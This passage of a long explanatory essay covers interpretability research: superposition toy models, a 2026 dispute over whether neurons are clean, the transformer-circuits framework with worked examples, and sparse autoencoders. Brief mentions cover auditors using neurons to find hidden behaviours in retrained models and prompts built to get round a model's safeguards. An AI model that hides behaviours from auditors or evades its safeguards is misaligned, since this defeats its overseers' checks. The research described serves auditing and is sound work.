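Researchers at Anthropic and Harvard took up the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths, *x*, into fewer neurons and then rebuild it:

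x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights that compresses the features, and Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, expands them again. The network adds a constant, b, to each result, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible, with larger penalties for errors on more important features.

The best-known figure shows how a network represents five features in two neurons, with each feature drawn as an arrow on a plane. When the features are always present, the network keeps the two most important, at right angles, and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, four arrows form a cross. At 90 percent, all five fit, and their tips form a pentagon.

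Neighboring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If every arrow has a length of about 1.20 and b is −0.447, the network gives these results for features of strength 1:

| Features present | Network's output |
|---|---|
| None | All 0 |
| One | 1 for that feature, 0 for the rest |
| Two neighbors | 1.45 for each, 0 for the rest |
| Two that aren't neighbors | 0 for both, and 0.45 for the absent feature between them |

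The last row shows a bad failure, because the network loses both features and outputs one that isn't there. But if each feature is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 8 percent of cases. If each is present 1 percent of the time, that falls to about 0.1 percent, so packing five features into two neurons does very little harm.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can do some computation on features stored this way. They suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, researchers would need to recover the larger network before they could interpret the real one.

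The pentagon made a claim about high-dimensional geometry easy to remember and explain, but it also made the experiment's assumptions easy to forget. The researchers decided in advance what the features were, made them rare and independent, and gave the network too few neurons. They described their main contribution as demonstrating superposition in a fairly natural setup, which suggested that it "may also occur in practice". A real image network might instead group related features together, but this could not happen in the toy task because none of its features were related.

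Other researchers quickly built on the idea. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, extended the toy experiments to networks trained on so little data that they memorize it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a small language model. Evidence from real networks accumulated more slowly. *Computation in Superposition* presents a handmade network that recognizes valid pairs of first and last names, and notes that many researchers believe in the idea but few can point to concrete examples of such computation.

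Writers kept using the original examples. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reprinted the car circuit but warned that polysemantic neurons are an observation and superposition is only one explanation for them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* brought the cat-and-car neuron and the toy models to a general audience.

*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer for newcomers, describes a way to test whether a cat-and-car neuron detects sleekness. If it does, images synthesized to activate it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. The explainer reports that researchers have run such experiments on similar neurons and found only cats and cars. But this result is evidence only against sleekness, and the neuron might detect some other shared property that nobody had thought of.

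### Cammarata's new reading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this is roughly what happened. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He writes that the examples that convinced much of the field, himself included, were errors.

He says that the car circuit was the only example of its kind that he and Olah showed, and the only one he ever saw. They had assumed that later neurons would read the car feature back out of the dog neurons, but he now says that none reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. According to a News Room America summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he told *MIT Technology Review* that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

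Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones during training, which can in turn lead to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history connects two functions that might look unrelated in the finished neuron. Under superposition, a network could instead combine things just because they rarely occur together, and the combination would reveal almost nothing.

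To test this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements, developed since the original, that help deep layers learn. He kept the network's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he counts 99 to 100 percent of those in the improved version's last layer as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars, but the small network doesn't mix cars with unrelated things.

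The essay also covers language models, whose neurons can have strong positive or negative activations. Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

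He warns that these figures depend on the threshold. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten tokens about the *Titanic*, 3 on ninety tokens about other voyages, and 0.5 on 900 unrelated tokens. Counting only activations above half the maximum makes the neuron appear to respond only to the *Titanic*. Counting the strongest 10 percent adds the ninety tokens about other voyages, and counting every activation gives mostly unrelated tokens. Cammarata found something similar in a real *Titanic* neuron, whose weaker activations include voyages in general and steam engines.

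Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred because the next word was going to be "boat". The audit tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata says that looking more closely at seemingly unrelated jobs almost always turns up something like this. He may be right, but a researcher who keeps looking until an exception makes sense will find some imaginary patterns as well as real ones. *Curve Detectors* dealt with its mismatches in the same way.

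Cammarata considered not giving a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. Many readers noticed the number and missed the caveats. The next day, 高 (2026) announced in the headline of a Chinese article, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, that AI is not a black box and that 99 percent of neurons are clearly visible. Cammarata's 99 percent referred to one layer of a retrained image network.

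### Objections from Potts, Hilton and Nanda

The essay runs to 26,000 words, and one admirer called it the most important AI paper of the year. *MIT Technology Review* reported that others were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata's own term, "working hypothesis", isn't far from "hunch". Potts's second point is harder to answer, because even if every neuron is readable, researchers still have to work out what a network does with them.

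Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, so they could both be right. If researchers correctly labeled all 4,000 neurons in one layer and all 4,000 in the next, they would have 8,000 labels, but there would be 16 million pairs of neurons, one from each layer, that might affect each other. Hilton's figure is closer to what someone would need to predict how a model will behave.

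Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. The previous year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his colleagues had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering as their main goal, so a better unit for it matters less to their plans.

Cammarata accepted part of this. He told the magazine that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the findings were not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

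### The studies that followed

In a companion paper published in November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, supplied some of the evidence Potts wanted. They grouped each neuron's activations by their causes and effects, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers also acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, including one that usually responds to "Colorado" and occasionally to "tornado".

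In one of several tests of the written descriptions of neurons, a language model given only a description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The test was easier than it sounds because the comparison passages were random text. The description "American geography" might distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text, but not from a passage about Utah.

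A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with ones a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that the method could have fixed. The models also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token collection, a good sign that the descriptions captured what the neurons respond to most.

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship program, also defended neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to mentions of the evangelist who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases it adds "John". Someone who looked only at these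 seemingly unrelated inputs could easily call the neuron polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether any of this is useful. The neurons they selected usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in retrained models. Potts would need to see tools like these before agreeing that clean neurons make hard problems easier.

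The most direct criticism came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. inneratom-ai took as a limit the 2.9 percent rise in prediction error from Tigges and colleagues' test of one model, and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
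|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Someone who read one neuron label per second would need about four hours to read the labels for a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and 79 hours in the largest. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, the labels together make an explanation too long for a person to read. This doesn't refute Cammarata's 90 percent, because the labels could all be correct. inneratom-ai plans to test that figure in a separate labeling study.

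The result for the original model also depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons, called experts, and to one shared expert that is always active. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons their method keeps from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work's well-designed graphics but asked what text it was based on. People who use interpretability for safety care most about unusual situations, such as prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, nonsense, and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. A description that predicts a neuron's behavior on ordinary text might fail on exactly these inputs.

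### Who is right about superposition

The retrained networks are the best evidence in Cammarata's essay. If a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that unrelated things will share a neuron, while Cammarata's account predicts that neurons will cover broader categories. He reports broader categories across a 300-fold range of sizes. The evidence about the original InceptionV1 is less conclusive, because a clean version shows that the messiness was avoidable, but the original could still have contained superposition that a better design removed. Cammarata also retrained the original design, and says that its least legible neurons had broadened to cover related things rather than arbitrary ones.

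That conclusion depends on people's judgment of what counts as neighboring, and with enough ingenuity, someone can find a link between almost any two things. A fair test would mix the real groupings with random ones and ask people who don't know which is which to look for a sensible link in each. The pattern would be convincing if they found one in 90 of 100 real groupings and 20 of 100 random ones. If they found one in 70 of the random groupings, much of the apparent order would come from the people looking for it.

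Researchers could test the V-shape theory the way *Curve Detectors* tested curves. If plain drawings of a V in various colors strongly activate the cat-and-car neuron, Olah and colleagues were wrong to deny that it detected anything cats and cars share. If the neuron activates only when the drawing has fur or headlights, the V may be a coincidence. Anyone proposing the theory also has to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

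For language models, the two sides may be describing different parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry information between all the layers, so there is more pressure to compress it, whereas superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, the pentagon could be a fair picture of the residual stream even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

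Sparse autoencoders can split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 into cleaner features, but this doesn't show whether the network had combined those features arbitrarily. An autoencoder might separate cats from cars even if the network had combined them because both contain a V. A commenter on the earlier post about polysemanticity made the related point that a feature may look incoherent just because it tracks a concept the researcher doesn't know, such as entropy to someone who hasn't studied thermodynamics.

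The evidence from late 2026 makes it likely that researchers gave up on neurons too early, but it does not show that superposition is rare in neural networks generally. The main evidence that the original car circuit was an error is still Cammarata's account of it.

### What one picture did to a field's beliefs

Cammarata's account could be right about the picture even if it is wrong about superposition. *Zoom In* presented its claims as speculative and offered one car circuit, yet within a few years many researchers took superposition for granted. Readers could understand the figure in seconds, and they may have assumed that the car circuit had been tested as carefully as the curve detectors, which the same people had studied.

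Shone and Dunlap trace the move away from neurons to several observations by many different groups, including poor automatic descriptions of neurons and facts that seemed to be spread over many neurons. Language model neurons looked bad on every early measure, so researchers would probably have tried sparse autoencoders even if *Zoom In* had left out the car circuit. The picture had more influence on how they explained the problem, because it gave them a reason to think that the groupings within neurons were arbitrary and so not worth studying for their own sake.

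Nobody seems to have publicly rechecked the circuit in more than six years, although InceptionV1 is freely available and rechecking it only requires looking at which later neurons use the dog neurons' output. The thread also had an open chat channel and asked for critical comments. But researchers had moved on to language models, and few people get credit for re-examining an old figure.

The 2026 essay could have the same effect in the opposite direction. It is long, heavily illustrated and widely shared, and "iy" growing into "do it yourself" is as easy to remember as a neuron for cats and cars. It also has commercial stakes. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

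Unlike readers of *Zoom In*, skeptical readers of the essay can pick their own neurons instead of relying on Cammarata's examples, because he published the retrained network in a form anyone can browse. inneratom-ai published a first set of measurements on other models within about six weeks.

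## "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" and the vocabulary it spread

Olah and colleagues could see how a curve detector worked from a five-by-five grid of weights, because each weight belongs to a fixed position in the image. An attention head has no such grid. It connects different positions in every text, so its weights mean little until someone works out what they multiply. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites a transformer's equations so that they give the same outputs but split the calculation into parts that a person can examine one at a time.

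"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits," by a team Olah led at Anthropic, covers only toy models with at most two layers. It leaves out the MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters. The paper's vocabulary has lasted better than its models, and people on both sides of the dispute over superposition use it.

### The residual stream

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in most of the paper's models. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds its result back. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. They thought it stored information about other tokens as well as the current one, whereas the name other researchers often used, the embedding, suggests a description of only the current token. After the last layer, a table of weights turns the total into a score for every possible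 next token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

Because layers only add to the stream, the final scores are sums. If the token's starting values contribute 1 point to the score for "mind", one head contributes 4 and another takes away 0.5, the total is 4.5, and a researcher can study each contribution separately. (Real models also rescale the stream each time a layer reads it, which the paper mostly sets aside.)

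Researchers can also calculate a connection between layers that are far apart. Suppose an early layer adds 2 to some direction in the stream when it detects a name, and a much later layer multiplies the value in that direction by −3. A name then changes the later layer's input by −6. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

A layer of neurons is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The team concluded that these neurons must be communicating in superposition, and Linsefors expected to find superposition in the stream for the same reason.

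"A Mathematical Framework" also concluded that the residual stream's individual coordinates should have no special meaning, because rotating them, and rotating every matrix that reads or writes them to match, leaves the model's output unchanged. This is true of the architecture, but in March 2023 Anthropic reported that individual coordinates do have special meaning in trained models. It provisionally attributed this to Adam, a training method that scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate.

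### Where a head looks and what it copies

The standard description of an attention head has four tables of weights. The query and key tables turn each token's part of the stream into two short lists of numbers, a query and a key. Comparing the current token's query with each earlier token's key determines how much attention that earlier token gets. The value table extracts information from the earlier tokens, and the output table writes a mixture of that information, weighted by attention, into the stream.

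Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the query and key tables affect the result only through their product, and so do the value and output tables. They therefore describe a head as two circuits. The QK circuit determines where the head looks, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there and how that changes the prediction. At position *i*, the head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

to the stream. Here xⱼ is the stream at position *j*, W_OV is the product of the output and value tables, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The shares come from the QK circuit and add up to 1.

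Nobody would run a model with each head's value and output tables multiplied together. If a head works with lists of 64 numbers and the stream has 768, the separate tables contain 98,304 weights, while their product contains 589,824. Engineers write models in a form that runs fast, and Elhage and colleagues think the form that is easiest to understand is probably different.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also describes the attention heads in a layer differently from how engineers implement them. Engineers concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into blocks, one for each head, shows that each head independently adds its own result to the residual stream. In a review titled *Transformer Circuits*, a reader calls the paper dense but finds this description more intuitive.

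### A three-token example

In a model with a single attention layer and no neurons, the whole calculation fits on one line. The model multiplies a token by the embedding table, E, adds what the heads contribute, and multiplies the result by the unembedding table, U. With two heads, this has the form

U(1 + H₁ + H₂)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E.

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum in which every term is a path from the input tokens to the output scores. The term UE is the direct path, which bypasses the heads. It depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms is a path through one head.

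For example, suppose a model with one head receives "keep that in" and the possible next words are "the", "mind" and "bay". The QK circuit compares "in" with the tokens so far and scores "keep" at 2.08 and both "that" and "in" at 0. To turn these scores into shares of attention, the model raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 8, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 10. "Keep" gets 0.8 and the other two tokens get 0.1 each.

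If "keep" had all the attention, the OV circuit would add 5 points each to "mind" and "bay". It adds nothing for the other two tokens. Since "keep" has 0.8 of the attention, the head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 points each to "mind" and "bay".

| | "the" | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "in" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Head | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total score | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Probability | 9% | 67% | 24% |

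The direct path alone would give "the" a probability of 84 percent and "mind" 11 percent. The head makes "mind" the most likely word because of "keep", two tokens earlier. Elhage and colleagues call a pattern like "keep … in mind" a skip-trigram because it has three tokens with a gap after the first.

The head also raises the probability of "bay" from 4 to 24 percent, although hardly anyone writes "keep that in bay". The QK circuit depends on the earlier token and the current one, and the OV circuit depends on the earlier token and the next one, so no table combines all three. A head that helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely.

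Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs in their models' weights. They called their printed examples "slightly cherry-picked", but they also linked to unselected lists of the largest weights. These bugs are the best evidence that the notation was useful, because the equations show exactly why a model prefers "in bay", which looks like a random mistake from the output alone.

Even with this method, the models are too large to read in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has 2.5 billion entries, so 12 heads with two tables each have 60 billion. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database, because they could explain any entry but nobody could keep all of them in mind.

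"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses eigenvalues to summarize a table with one measure. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that the tokens in the combination tend to raise their own scores, which suggests that the head copies. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

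The team warned that the measure can fail, which is easy to check with two tokens:

| Token the head attends to | Effect on A's score | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −4 |
| B | +2 | +5 |

This table has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 3, but attending to A lowers A's own score. The team still used the measure because it matched what they saw when they inspected the tables.

### Induction heads

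A head in a one-layer model can copy a token only to places where that token is generally plausible. In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use what a first-layer head has written to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that small models mostly used this to form induction heads, which complete [A][B] … [A] with [B].

Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has occurred once, and the text has just reached a second "D".

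1. At the first "urs", a head in the first layer attends to the token before it and writes to the stream that this token was "D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head's query matches positions that come just after a "D", so it attends to the first "urs".
3. Its OV circuit copies "urs", which becomes the most likely next token.

Without the first-layer head, the second "D" could match only the earlier "D", and the model would copy the wrong token. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the first-layer head changes the induction head's keys. Heads can also change one another's queries (Q-composition) or pass along information that another head has already moved (V-composition).

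This helps explain why attention maps had misled people. A map of the first-layer head shows that it attends to the previous token, but not that it helps the model repeat a name from several pages back. A head's own map is a good guide to what it does only when the head acts alone, without feeding another head.

To check that the model had not simply learned that "urs" often follows "D", the team tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though the usual statistics of language are useless on such text. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, and other researchers can repeat the test on any small model.

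The team also checked the weights. They had chosen these heads for their strong connections to the first layer, so they asked whether finding K-composition in them was circular. They concluded that it wasn't, because a strong connection could have had negative eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues for every induction head were strongly positive.

After publication, the team found a mistake in the figure that displayed those connections. Their software had changed the order of several tables before measuring the size of their product. This shortcut is valid for eigenvalues but not for size. For example, suppose operation P keeps the first of two numbers and sets the second to zero, while operation Q replaces the first number with the second and sets the second to zero. Applied to (3, 7), Q followed by P gives (7, 0), but P followed by Q gives (0, 0).

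Elhage and colleagues put the original and corrected figures side by side. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. The explanation still held, though the model was more complicated than the original figure had suggested.

### How the paper explains its ideas

The paper starts with a summary of its results and a review of transformers. It then builds up from models with no attention layers to models with two, usually describing what a part does in words before giving the equation. Side notes cover exceptions that would interrupt the argument, and an appendix lists the symbols with their dimensions. The paper repeats its main ideas several times, which makes it longer but lets readers start in the middle.

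Before explaining induction heads, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives readers an interactive diagram of the heads processing the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Readers can isolate one head and hover over a token to see where the head attends. The text suggests looking at the tokens that make up "Dursley" and "Potters", so a careful reader may work out the pattern before reading about it. It also warns that one famous paragraph can't show what a head does in general, and a test on random tokens follows soon after.

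The diagram multiplies each token's attention by the size of the information the head moves from it. When no token is relevant to a head, the head often attends to a default token and copies almost nothing from it. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a default token whose information has size 0.1, and 0.1 to "Potter", whose information has size 5. An ordinary attention map would make the default token look nine times as important as "Potter", but the diagram gives the default token 0.09 and "Potter" 0.5.

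Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on neurons "a major weakness of our work" and estimate that their methods cover less than a third of a large model's parameters.

The paper's list of contributions treats explaining as research work. In 2017, Olah and Carter had complained that researchers got no credit for it. The list credits Olah with discovering induction heads and drafting the article, and Nanda with major improvements to how the draft taught its ideas. It also names six colleagues who tried out explanations and gave feedback. They worked at Anthropic, so their feedback doesn't show how well outsiders would follow the argument.

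### Exercises, software and lab-meeting notes

Anthropic released a good deal of teaching material with the paper, including exercises on how networks carry out algorithms, as well as videos that it describes in its index as "very rough informal talks". The team also published PySvelte, the software behind many of the interactive diagrams.

Anthropic described Garcon, its tool for looking inside models of any size, but did not release it, so outsiders could copy the paper's diagrams more easily than its experiments. Neel Nanda later created TransformerLens, an open-source library for similar work on GPT-style models.

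From May 2023, the team also published small findings as "Circuits Updates", and the index lists 17 by November 2025. In each one, the team asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share for "a few minutes at a lab meeting", rather than as "a mature paper".

The April 2024 update shows how varied these notes are. In it, Olah and three colleagues proposed a new way to train sparse autoencoders, tried it briefly and found the features about as good as before. Tom Henighan argued that the superposition hypothesis could be useful even if it is wrong, just as the mistaken theory that a fluid called caloric carried heat was useful. Olah re-explained an algorithm from the 2021 paper because "we didn't really explain why this algorithm works".

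"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) describes an algorithm that measures how much a model depends on information that passes through several heads in turn. The algorithm runs the model repeatedly with the attention patterns fixed. On the first run it saves each head's output but adds nothing to the residual stream, so only the direct path affects the prediction. On the next run it adds the saved outputs, which restores paths through one head, and saves the new outputs for the run after that. The paper used this method to show that paths through two heads made little difference to its two-layer model's predictions.

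The updates seem a good way to publish work that no journal would want, including failures. But a reader who finds one result through a search engine may miss the request at the top of the page and cite the result like any other.

### Who adopted the terms

Olah reported in a summary of later work, added to the 2021 paper in February 2023, that several groups had reproduced the general results on induction heads. Chan and colleagues tested the heads more rigorously with their own method, causal scrubbing. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a repeated mechanism like an induction head could learn a simple formula from examples in its input, in effect by simulating gradient descent.

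Wang and colleagues described a larger circuit of attention heads. In a sentence where John and Mary go shopping and John then hands over some milk, the circuit picks "Mary" as the recipient. Olah noted that they had studied it only on a narrow range of sentences.

Some of this is independent confirmation, which is better evidence than shared vocabulary. The models also made replication easy. In a recruiting post for engineers, Anthropic later wrote that its early papers took "relatively little engineering" and that its newer research takes far more. Outsiders will probably find it harder to repeat the newer results, however clearly the team explains them.

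Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to "resolve some research debt", because definitions were scattered across papers that weren't written as introductions. The glossary covers induction circuits, bottleneck activations and privileged bases, and often gives the reasoning behind a term as well as its meaning. It treats a privileged basis (coordinates that have a meaning of their own) as a matter of degree, partly because of the effect of the Adam optimizer. Nanda also acknowledges that "circuit" is a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term".

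In a later reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda calls the paper an "absolute classic" and picks out the parts to study closely. Nanda also made a video tutorial, which people reportedly find more useful if they read the paper first.

Nanda co-wrote the paper, so this material shows how the vocabulary reached newcomers but is weak evidence that outsiders thought it important. Some readers who had no part in the work do consider it important. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) explains the paper from the beginning and calls the framework the foundation for everything that followed in mechanistic interpretability. That is an overstatement, since the Circuits thread came first and later work with sparse autoencoders depends much less on the equations. But the review shows that people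 were still learning the field from this paper more than four years after it came out.

### What Anthropic asks of newcomers

In April 2024, Olah, Carter and colleagues estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Their own team had 17 people, about a third of the total, so its habits had a large influence on the field.

Anthropic's job advertisement for *Research Scientist, Interpretability* lists the 2021 paper among the team's notable publications. The job requires original research, building software to visualize results, and communicating findings inside and outside the company. Applicants should be able to explain why they did their earlier work and teach the team what they learned from it, and they should enjoy writing up results "even when they're null".

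In the April 2025 update, Sam Zimmerman advises experienced engineers preparing for such a job to spend time on the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the difficulties of basic science. Zimmerman advises academics to learn to write clean, reasonably fast code and work in a shared codebase, for instance by fixing bugs in established open-source projects. This advice fits the team's approach, in which the people who find a result also program the diagrams that display it.

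Good papers may also help with recruitment. Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on another team at Anthropic before joining its interpretability team, said in the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability* that the field's "fascinating, often beautiful papers" had first drawn him in. He said he also moved because the company's models had improved.

### The 2025 revision

In the July 2025 update, Olah revisited the 2021 framework. The team originally relied on eigenvalues because they couldn't yet separate features that overlap in the stream. Now that they had sparse autoencoders, Olah could describe heads by what they do to features:

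| Head | What it does with feature X |
|---|---|
| Copying head | Turns X into "say X", which makes the model output X |
| Previous-token head | Turns X into "the previous token was X" |
| Induction head | Looks for positions where the previous token was X, then copies what it finds there |

The new description keeps the two circuits and explains why eigenvalues had worked. If each feature leads mainly to its own "say" feature, a table of features against "say" features has its large values on the diagonal, and such a table usually has positive eigenvalues. In small models, single tokens are close enough to being features that the 2021 team could measure this without an autoencoder.

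This makes the framework easier to understand, since a reader can follow "X becomes say X" without knowing linear algebra. It should also help with heads that the eigenvalues described badly. The 2021 paper mentions heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Such a head would turn "plural" into "say something plural", which is a clearer description than saying it approximately copies tokens.

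But Olah presents these tables as what the team expects to find and gives no measurements of real heads. The description also assumes that researchers can find the right features, which critics of sparse autoencoders dispute. Anthropic has since worked on checking such accounts with methods and tools for examining individual heads.

### Publishing without journal review

Anthropic published the 2021 paper on its own website instead of sending it to a journal, an approach *Distill*'s editors had recommended for most articles earlier that year. Elhage and colleagues thank five outside researchers, including Martin Wattenberg and Peter Hase, for detailed comments that "exceeded anything one might reasonably hope for". Readers later reported typos and broken links, and the team published its own correction.

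Authors who choose their own reviewers may miss the people most likely to disagree. Their comments are also private, whereas *Distill* published its reviews. An ordinary referee probably wouldn't have found the software bug, because the faulty figure looked plausible and led to a mostly correct explanation. But a referee might well have objected to the claim that large models form many induction heads, because the paper left most of the evidence for a later one, published on the same website in March 2022.

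The lack of review matters less for the central claims about toy models, because anyone can check the equations and other groups have reproduced the behavior of induction heads. Independent review would be more valuable for later papers about Anthropic's commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

Complaints about the paper's length are also fair. It covers notation, several models, a survey of related work and ideas for future research, and a newcomer can't easily tell which parts matter. In his reading list, Nanda solves much of this problem by telling readers where to concentrate. The paper could have opened with similar guidance.

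A broader criticism is that researchers like these built a field of their own beside an existing one. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how a separate mechanistic community formed in parallel with researchers in natural language processing (NLP) who were already studying the insides of language models. They find four meanings of "mechanistic":

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
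| Narrow technical | Work that makes a claim about causes |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | A particular movement of researchers |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research |

The 2021 paper is "mechanistic" in the narrow technical sense, because it explains which parts of a model produce a prediction and removes some paths to see whether they matter. A page that only displays the texts on which a neuron fires is mechanistic in the broad sense. If writers use the word for both, readers may assume that the page's explanation has been tested as thoroughly as the paper's.

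Elhage and colleagues wrote that most of their mathematical observations weren't new, and that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths. They credited Kobayashi and colleagues with adjusting attention maps for the amount of information moved. They said they couldn't do justice to the large literature on BERT, an earlier language model, and recommended a review of it. They saw their own contribution as using this mathematics to explain what a model computes from start to finish, whereas studies of BERT's heads had mostly described attention patterns.

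These citations counter the charge that the paper ignored earlier work, but new names can still keep readers from finding older research. Someone who searches for "residual stream" will mostly find papers written after 2021 and may miss years of studies that call the same numbers embeddings. The paper's table of symbols gives both names, which is an easy and sensible remedy, but the table comes at the end of a long article.

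According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers have since embraced the word "mechanistic" themselves. This should help the two groups find each other's papers, but it also makes the word less informative, because readers now have to check whether an author who uses it has tested a causal claim or only looked inside the model.

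## Feature dashboards and explanations written by machines

A feature dashboard is a web page about one feature of a language model. It shows the texts that activate the feature and evidence of how the feature changes the model's predictions. Researchers need these pages because a sparse autoencoder's features come without names.

Bricken and colleagues published dashboards for all the features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, their 2023 study of a very small language model. Researchers have since used language models to write explanations of features, first as one-line labels and more recently as whole paragraphs. These explanations are much faster to read than a dashboard, but they leave out the evidence a reader needs to check them.

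### How the autoencoder finds features

The model in the study has a single layer of 512 neurons. For each token, the autoencoder approximates the list of 512 activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each f is that feature's activation on this token, and b is a constant. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most, the autoencoder had 4,096 features. They trained it on about 8 billion samples to minimize

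squared error + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

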